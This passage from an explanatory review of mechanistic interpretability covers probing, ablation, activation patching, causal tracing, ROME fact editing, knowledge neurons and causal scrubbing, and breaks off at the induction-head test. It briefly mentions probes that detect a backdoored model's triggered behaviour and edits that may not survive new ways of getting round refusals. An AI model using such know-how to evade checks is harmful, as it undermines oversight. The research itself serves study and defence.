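# Findings in mechanistic interpretability that were later weakened, revised or contradicted

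## What a claim about a network's inner workings says, and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts and computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. People design the training procedure but do not write the resulting program, which is encoded in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

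The field's findings since then include places in a network that seem to store a fact, and small groups of parts that seem to carry out a whole task. When other researchers re-examined several of the best-known findings, they found something narrower or weaker than first reported, or something different. To follow those revisions, a reader needs to know a little about the inside of such a network and what the standard tests can show.

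### One prompt through a transformer

Most of these findings concern transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities.

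*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small hypothetical mechanism for completing the prompt "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The model first turns each of the two tokens into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running sum, called the residual stream, at the token's position. Every later part of the model adds to this sum. These parts are arranged in successive layers, each with several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons). An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and adding its result to the stream at another. An MLP works on each position separately.

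In the invented example, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and adds a vector to the stream that raises the logit of "Prize". Without the head, that position would hold only "Peace", and the logit of "talks" might be just as high as that of "Prize".

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

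$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the initial vectors, each further term is what one layer's heads or MLP added, and $h'_k$ is the stream between a layer's heads and its MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because every contribution is a separate term, a researcher can delete or replace one and then run the rest of the model.

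Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input. A component is a part that can be altered separately. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out some behaviour; the head and the neuron above form a circuit. A subspace is a direction, or a set of directions, in the space of activations. A single head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Components can therefore write to different subspaces without interfering with one another.

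### Probing: is the information there?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. The researcher runs the trained model on labelled texts, saves the activations at some layer, trains the probe on them and measures how well it predicts the labels (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In the invented model, a researcher could train a probe on the stream at "Peace", after the first layer, to tell whether the previous word was "Nobel". If the probe succeeded, that information would be present at that spot.

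Even this modest conclusion needs a baseline. Belinkov cites studies in which probes could decode a good deal even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, use a control task. They give the words random labels, train the same kind of probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. It tended to be high for simple linear probes and low for more complex ones.

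The larger problem is that a property can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. The researcher trains the probe after the model, on a different task, so the result doesn't show what the model does with the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this with training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the information may be present in a form that this probe cannot detect.

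For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a network. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that flagged the triggered behaviour of a model with a planted backdoor, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Such probes can serve as an alarm, but they don't explain how the model works.

### Ablation: does the behaviour suffer without the part?

The obvious next step is to remove, or ablate, the part. Ablating the head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit should keep "Nobel" from reaching the last position, and the logit of "Prize" should fall. The network cannot run without a value in place of the missing activation, so the researcher has to choose one, and the choice affects what the experiment tests.

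| Type | What goes in the activation's place | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the behaviour survive if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over a set of inputs | Does the behaviour depend on how this component's output varies within that set? |
| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another input | Does the behaviour depend on what the component registers as different between the two inputs? |

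Suppose a component only marks the text as English. Zero ablation removes the mark, which may spoil the prediction of "Prize" even though the component has nothing to do with prizes. Mean ablation over a set of English phrases keeps the mark, because it is the same in every phrase. More generally, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. Zero is an arbitrary value, and can push the model into states far from those of normal use. The paper also found that the scores of published circuits changed with the choice of ablation.

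If the behaviour does suffer, the component is relevant, but the result doesn't show what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted the regions downstream, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself contributed.

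If removing a component does not harm the behaviour, the component may still matter, because other parts of a language model can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little until a researcher disables another head, then take over its function. In one study they cite, compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30% of what the missing part normally does.

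### Activation patching: does changing the part change the behaviour?

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The researcher repeats this for the other components of interest.

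Patching gives more control than plain deletion because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out the components that track the language. However, the result concerns only the difference between the chosen prompts. A component that represents "the answer is a place" would never show up, however important it was, because the answer is a place in both prompts.

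Patching can be done in two directions. In noising, also called resample ablation, the researcher puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and checks which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one and checks which ones restore it. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and the two can identify different components. With random words as the altered prompt in the "Nobel Peace" model, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Denoising only the head does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still lacks the correct input for "Peace". Denoising only the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects everything upstream of it.

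The pattern reverses when either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior. Noising one part changes nothing, because the other still produces the behavior, while denoising either part restores it. A researcher who tested only by noising or only by denoising could miss part of the circuit, even if they ran the test correctly.

Passing all these tests does not show what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, a Qwen model added and subtracted clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability roughly sixfold. On other kinds of prompt, the same ablation lowered it by at most 0.486. Probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's own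 activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

That evidence suggests that the head selects the operation. To test this, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation, taken from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something broad about the context. Quirke does not rule out a portable "add" signal in components outside the test.

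### The four parts of a claim

A finding is easier to judge when split into four parts. A full claim about the invented circuit might be that this head and this neuron (the component) complete a set phrase by combining its words (the function) on the prompt "Nobel Peace" (the inputs), and account for 90% of the model's preference for "Prize" (the amount).

The component can be anything from a whole layer to a single neuron or a subspace. Researchers who name a circuit usually don't claim that it is the smallest one that could produce the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers mostly test only whether the named parts are sufficient to produce it.

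The function is the hardest part to establish, because many descriptions fit the same effect. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities should not change. A good control also helps. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, and tested whether the models' later explanations of their answers drew on that cue. In the strongest case, the cue's identity was easy to read along one direction in the activations, and intervening on that direction had a clear effect. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on information about which option the expert had endorsed.

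A claim most easily goes beyond its evidence in the range of inputs it covers. A circuit tested on "Nobel Peace" might play no role when the input is "Nobel Prize in" or another set phrase. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe relying on hand-picked examples as a common pitfall in the field. They advise testing on random or complete slices of data and reporting the failures.

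For the amount, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. They ablate everything outside the circuit and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit alone}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

If the full model scores "Prize" 4 points above "talks" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit is 75% faithful. Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, because some heads push against the right answer and a circuit without them can favor that answer more strongly than the model does. Such a circuit still fails to match the model. A second measure, completeness, is whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the researcher removes the same parts from both. It can reveal backup components that the circuit lacks.

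The measure itself can be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

Published claims seldom spell all this out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask authors to name the exact quantity they are estimating and the interventions behind it. If editing some activations makes a model refuse more requests, researchers can conclude that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found "the refusal mechanism" or that the edit will work against new ways of getting round refusals.

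*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would link the measured effect to the proposed mechanism. Five of the ten offered a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the results can't be generalized to the whole field, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known papers.

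### What later tests can do to a claim

A later study can change any of the four parts, and "it failed to replicate" is too imprecise to describe most of these changes. The examples here are invented.

In the mildest outcome, the original results stand, but the claim applies to a narrower range of inputs than first thought. For example, an attention head that marks plural nouns in English might not mark them in German.

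A claim can also become weaker while its scope stays the same. For example, a circuit credited with 90% of a model's performance at closing brackets might recover only 50% under a stricter ablation on the same prompts. The circuit still contributes to the task, but half of the performance now depends on parts of the model that have not been identified.

A claim can also be revised when the data hold up but someone explains them differently. For example, a neuron thought to detect sarcasm may actually respond to exclamation marks, which every sarcastic sentence in the original dataset happened to contain. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a new kind of test, here sarcasm without exclamation marks, because more sentences of the old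 kind would fit both equally well.

Refutation is the strongest outcome and needs the most evidence. For example, the claim that a model counts letters with one particular head is refuted if the model counts just as well, on the original prompts, after researchers remove that head and every part that could stand in for it. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the model might use the information by a route that the experiment did not affect.

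Whether a result contradicts a claim depends on whether the claim is the one in the original paper or the one that later papers cite. Elhage and colleagues analyzed only toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and wrote that fully reverse engineering large models was still a very long way off. A surprising result in a large model can contradict a later claim that their paper explains language models in general, but not what they wrote.

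Hedges can be hard to identify, even for readers looking for them. In a second audit by Lin and Liu, two people judged from the titles and abstracts of 30 papers how fully the authors had disclosed their assumptions, and they agreed on only 57% of the papers. They disagreed, for example, about whether an informal remark about limitations should count as disclosure.

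## Where a fact is stored, and whether that tells you where to edit it

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has that fact somewhere in its weights, and anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact or delete a private one would like to know where. "Where" can mean three things. It can mean which activations carry information about the fact while the model processes the prompt. It can mean which weights store the fact, by turning "Space Needle" into "Seattle". Or it can mean which weights someone can edit so that the model gives a different answer, however the question is worded, without disturbing other facts.

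All three could be the same few layers. Much of the early work assumed they were, and used evidence about one as evidence about the others.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied the flow of facts with a method they call causal tracing. It is a form of denoising, with random noise in place of an altered prompt. After a normal run, the researchers add the noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", which usually costs the model the right answer. In a third run they keep the noise but restore one activation from the normal run, at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

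$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. This early effect was new, whereas a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, was to be expected. MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points at the early site and attention for only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When the team froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the MLPs above those layers retrieved the fact.

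Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add memorized properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### ROME's rank-one edit

Tracing alters activations, so by itself it shows only how information flows through the model. To study the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory in which each key retrieves a value. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

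Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The researchers first compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the pattern over a set of short random texts that end in the subject's name. They then search for a value $v_*$, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally they change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

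$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys commonly occur and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. The added term is rank one, meaning it is one column times one row, so it can change the MLP's output along only one direction.

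To test ROME, the team compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a false statement with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases on reworded prompts. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did just as well on the edited prompt, but afterward the true answer was more probable for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

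Meng and colleagues then ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This roughly matched the tracing results, and they took it as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

### Testing the argument fact by fact

The reasoning that links tracing to editing has two premises and a conclusion:

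1. Causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact.
2. An edit works best where the model stores the fact.
3. So, for any given fact, the layers with the strongest tracing effect should be the ones where an edit works best.

Meng and colleagues found that tracing effects and edit success, each averaged over many facts, both peak in the middle layers. But the averages can peak together even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't indicate where that fact is best edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore checked facts one at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

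They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. Then they applied ROME at each of nine layers in turn and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

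$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse on facts with a strong trace there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9, but the edits also worked on many facts whose strongest trace was outside that range, including some in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

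Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the variance explained only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at that layer. The high scores elsewhere leave little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, which can hide a real relationship. But the team repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other editing tasks, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, scores on reworded prompts, and a localisation method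 that sets activations to zero.

The team used the other editing tasks to test whether knowing where a fact is stored might still help with other kinds of edits, such as erasing the fact, even if it doesn't help with overwriting it. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Subject in the prompt | What the edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Intact | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
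| Tracing reversal | Intact | Raise the probability of whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

Only fact forcing showed a notable relationship between tracing and editing success, and only when the edits used fine-tuning instead of ROME. In that case, tracing explained a further 3% of the variance, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. The relationship probably exists because fact forcing is the only task that uses the same noised input as causal tracing. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task an editor would do better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

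If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is too. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing might be right about where facts are stored, and the second premise is false. This is plausible because no step in ROME looks for the old fact. The search for $v_*$ continues until the model answers "Paris", whatever the remaining layers add. Such an edit might act through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, a concern that also applies to subspace patching. The first premise is doubtful as well, since restoring an activation shows that information passed through a point, but not which weights put it there. The experiments don't settle which premises are false. They also cover only two models, of at most 6 billion parameters, and short English prompts.

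The conjecture that any middle layer can hold any fact fits these results rather well. If it is true, an edit at layer 6 should work even on a fact stored at layer 17, so a successful edit at layer 6 would not be evidence that the fact was stored there.

### Good edits at random places

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference using truthfulness instead of a stored fact. Following earlier work, they trained probes on all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and picked the 16 heads where true and false answers were easiest to tell apart. Adding a vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and over 16 random draws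 the difference between the chosen and random heads was highly significant.

This may be weaker evidence of location than it looks, because the recipe computes its vector from the same activations that the probes use and so may simply suit the heads that the probes select. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, allowing changes only at those heads. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as the same training without the restriction. The same was often true at the random heads where the original recipe had seemed useless.

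Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so they also tested one head at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five each matched the unrestricted result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The heads that the probes picked kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may differ somewhat from other heads. There may also be many more ways to make a model truthful than to change where it places one landmark, and the experiment doesn't show how often random edits would work for single facts. The experiment is still a clear counterexample to the rule that an effective, tightly confined edit shows where a behaviour is located.

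### Knowledge neurons

A finer-grained claim put facts in individual neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported that they could trace a fact such as the capital of Canada to between two and five MLP neurons, typically in the top layers, which they called knowledge neurons. They scored each neuron by

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar w)\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets that activation to $w$. The right-hand side shows that the score amounts to a zero ablation of one neuron. When Dai and colleagues silenced the top-scoring neurons, the right answer became less probable and other answers changed little.

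Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In the language model BERT, they traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. They found the plural neuron in every noun pairing with "these" or "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts on the original measures, and in the same top layers. The original work lacked this kind of control. If the search finds a handful of neurons as readily for grammar as for facts, finding them is not evidence of factual knowledge in particular.

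Silencing the neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the sentences, so they did not determine its answer either. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. So the neuron seems to track, at least in part, which words tend to occur together.

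When Niu and colleagues applied causal tracing to grammatical prompts, they could not make out the split between an early MLP site and a late attention site, and many traces of facts lacked it as well. They also tested whether ROME's edits held when the fact was worded differently. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the target answer in 96 to nearly 100% of cases, but the change carried over to synonyms in only about 52%, and to the reversed statement in about 24 to 25%.

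Niu and colleagues conclude from this that MLPs hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge. This is partly a dispute over the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME's edits work in one direction and that the reversed statement needs a second edit, so the reversal failures don't contradict their paper. But the failures do make it hard to say that ROME had found and changed "the fact". Niu and colleagues think a fuller account that includes attention and whole circuits would give better control, and they don't share Hase's doubts about mechanistic understanding in general.

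### Old facts that come back

An edit can change the answer and still leave the old fact in the model. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited three recent models and then put extra text in front of the prompt. In their example, an edited model gives the new US president when prompted directly, but goes back to Joe Biden if the prompt starts with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". They call this kind of failure superficial editing. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 100% on the plain prompts, but when a prefix was added, the old answer returned in 38 to 62% of cases, depending on the type of prefix. With two newer editors, PMET and AlphaEdit, the old answer returned in more than 70% of cases when the prefix was a Wikipedia summary of that answer.

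Xie and colleagues measured these rates on a deliberately hard sample, keeping only cases that met their definition of superficial editing. Every prefix also mentions the old answer, so the model may sometimes relapse just by copying from the prompt. Their findings inside the model are more informative. At the subject's last token, the new answer stayed ahead of the old one through the early layers, so the edit had held there. The old answer came back through certain attention heads in later layers, which ROME does not edit. If those heads hold part of the original fact, no edit confined to a mid-layer MLP could have removed that part.

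Research on unlearning, which aims to delete information rather than replace it, met the same difficulty. Localised unlearning methods first select the weights that supposedly hold the unwanted knowledge, then update only those. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments and concluded in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that the set of weights such a method has to change is "not strictly determined". *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, summarises their experiments as showing that updates to randomly selected regions worked equally well.

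### Where better localisation does help

Causal tracing still provides information about how information flows through a model. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their result is about which layer to edit for a particular fact.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localisation can guide edits if the method is right. Causal tracing and similar methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. In their view, this ranks the components that extract a fact and turn it into output above the ones that look it up. Editing the extraction components then blocks one way of producing the fact, but the model can still produce it in other ways.

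The researchers used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Probes for the sport became much more accurate over certain layers, so they took the MLPs in those layers to be where the models look up the fact. They fine-tuned only those MLPs to make the models associate chosen athletes with a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, and separately the whole model.

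When the questions were changed to multiple-choice, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The team then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested whether they also recovered the true sports of the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, and about 20% in models edited at the lookup stage.

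The advantage was smaller on some tasks. When the edit had to make the model say that every player of one sport played golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. On CounterFact, the retraining test could not distinguish the methods, because little of the original knowledge came back after any of them. The experiments also support the doubts about causal tracing, since edits guided by it and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) likewise report strong results from combining existing unlearning algorithms with an improved way of choosing which weights to change, drawn from research on memorisation.

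None of these studies could check a proposed location against the true one, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting facts in known weights. They divided invented people into six groups and trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on their personal details, letting each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Then they used existing unlearning methods to delete the details of half the groups and measured how well each method's changes identified the weights assigned to those groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

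In the main experiment, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. An "oracle", a simple method for which the researchers specified the weights to change, scored 0.915. Judged by the model's answers alone, the existing method had looked nearly as successful. When the researchers retrained the models on other people's details, the model edited with the oracle also leaked the fewest deleted addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, the best existing method held up as well as the oracle.

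This is the best evidence that location can matter, but the facts were designed to have a definite location, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised, and they suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start.

### A successful edit as proof of location

Meng and colleagues' measurements have held up, but a successful edit did not prove what they thought it did. Hase and colleagues cite a dozen studies, including Meng and colleagues', that validated a location by intervening there and observing a change in behaviour. Such an experiment does not show whether the same intervention would have worked elsewhere in the network, or whether stronger evidence for a location goes with a better edit. Unlike many others, Meng and colleagues did compare layers, but only on average.

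A more demanding test would compare regions of equal size, use the best available edit for each, and score the results on new wordings and on attempts to recover the old answer. Guo and colleagues come closest to this with language models trained in the ordinary way. Even then, the comparison would only identify the best place found for an edit, and showing that the fact was stored there would require separate evidence. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on unlearning, accordingly treats evidence about location as one input to the decision about which weights to update, and allows that decision to change later.

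## Causal scrubbing and the standard account of induction heads

Researchers can test a claim about one layer by intervening on that layer. An explanation of a whole mechanism is harder to test because it names several components, describes what each one computes, and implies that the rest of the model is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a way to test all of these claims in a single experiment. When the team applied it to the induction head, one of the best-known mechanisms in language models, the standard explanation did much worse than one would expect from its reputation.

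### The two-head account

An attention head chooses which positions to copy information from by computing a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each position it could attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It also computes a third vector at each position, called the value, which contains the information it copies.

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later gets as far as "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "ley". In the account that Elhage and colleagues gave, two heads in successive layers produce it:

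1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now records that "urs" came just before.
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its query from the second "urs" and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

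After the pattern "A B ... A", an induction head predicts B. The mechanism needs two layers because the key at B must contain information from the previous position.

Elhage and colleagues had good evidence that heads in their two-layer, attention-only model behave this way. The heads attended to the right positions even in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text does not help. The weights also fitted the account, since the heads tended to match a token with earlier copies of itself and to raise the logit of whatever token they attended to. They called the two-head arrangement the "minimal way" to build an induction head and mentioned that some models have heads that match further back.

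They were more definite about their own model, reporting that its second-layer heads drew significantly on the first layer only through their keys, and only on one first-layer head. They later added a correction because a software bug had introduced an error into the diagram behind that claim.

### Turning an explanation into swaps

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. The model graph represents the network's computation from the input to the loss, a measure of prediction error. The interpretation graph is a simpler computation with steps a person can understand. The mapping assigns each of these steps to the part of the model that supposedly carries it out. Researchers may first rewrite the model graph, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still gives the same outputs on the whole dataset.

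Redwood Research illustrates causal scrubbing with an invented model that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number are irrelevant under this hypothesis.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap certain activations without changing the output. A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can be replaced by its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are greater than 3. B's activations on those two inputs are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

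The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. It picks a reference input and starts from the model's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and has a role in the interpretation, it draws a random input on which the corresponding step has the same value as on the reference input.
3. It moves on to whatever feeds into that part and repeats the procedure, with the newly drawn input as the reference.
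4. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, it uses activations from a randomly chosen input.
5. It computes the loss of the resulting patchwork, and averages this over many runs.

A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the swaps preserve everything that matters and the average loss should not change. To put the result on a scale, the researchers compute

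$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss when the relevant connection has been scrambled completely. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

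Redwood prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because calling a component "irrelevant" in such a hypothesis means only that its activations carry no information the behaviour depends on. The model might still perform worse with the component deleted. Resampling replaces the component's activation with one from another input, which keeps the properties its activations normally have and removes only their connection to the current input.

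The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes how zero and mean ablation can mislead. Both can put the model in an abnormal state, with arbitrary effects on the score. If a model gives larger answers when a component is set to its average, mean ablation will seem to do harm on inputs where the model's answers are already too high, and to help where they are too low. Setting a component to a constant also removes variation that the rest of the model may respond to. The appendix gives the example of a network that normally uses module M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so M2 looks useless. If M2's activation is instead replaced with one from another input, M2 still appears to be working, so the fallback stays off and the damage is visible.

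Resampling can push the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove information about the right one, because the replacement activation comes from another text. In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed instead replacing the activation with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

### The test on induction heads

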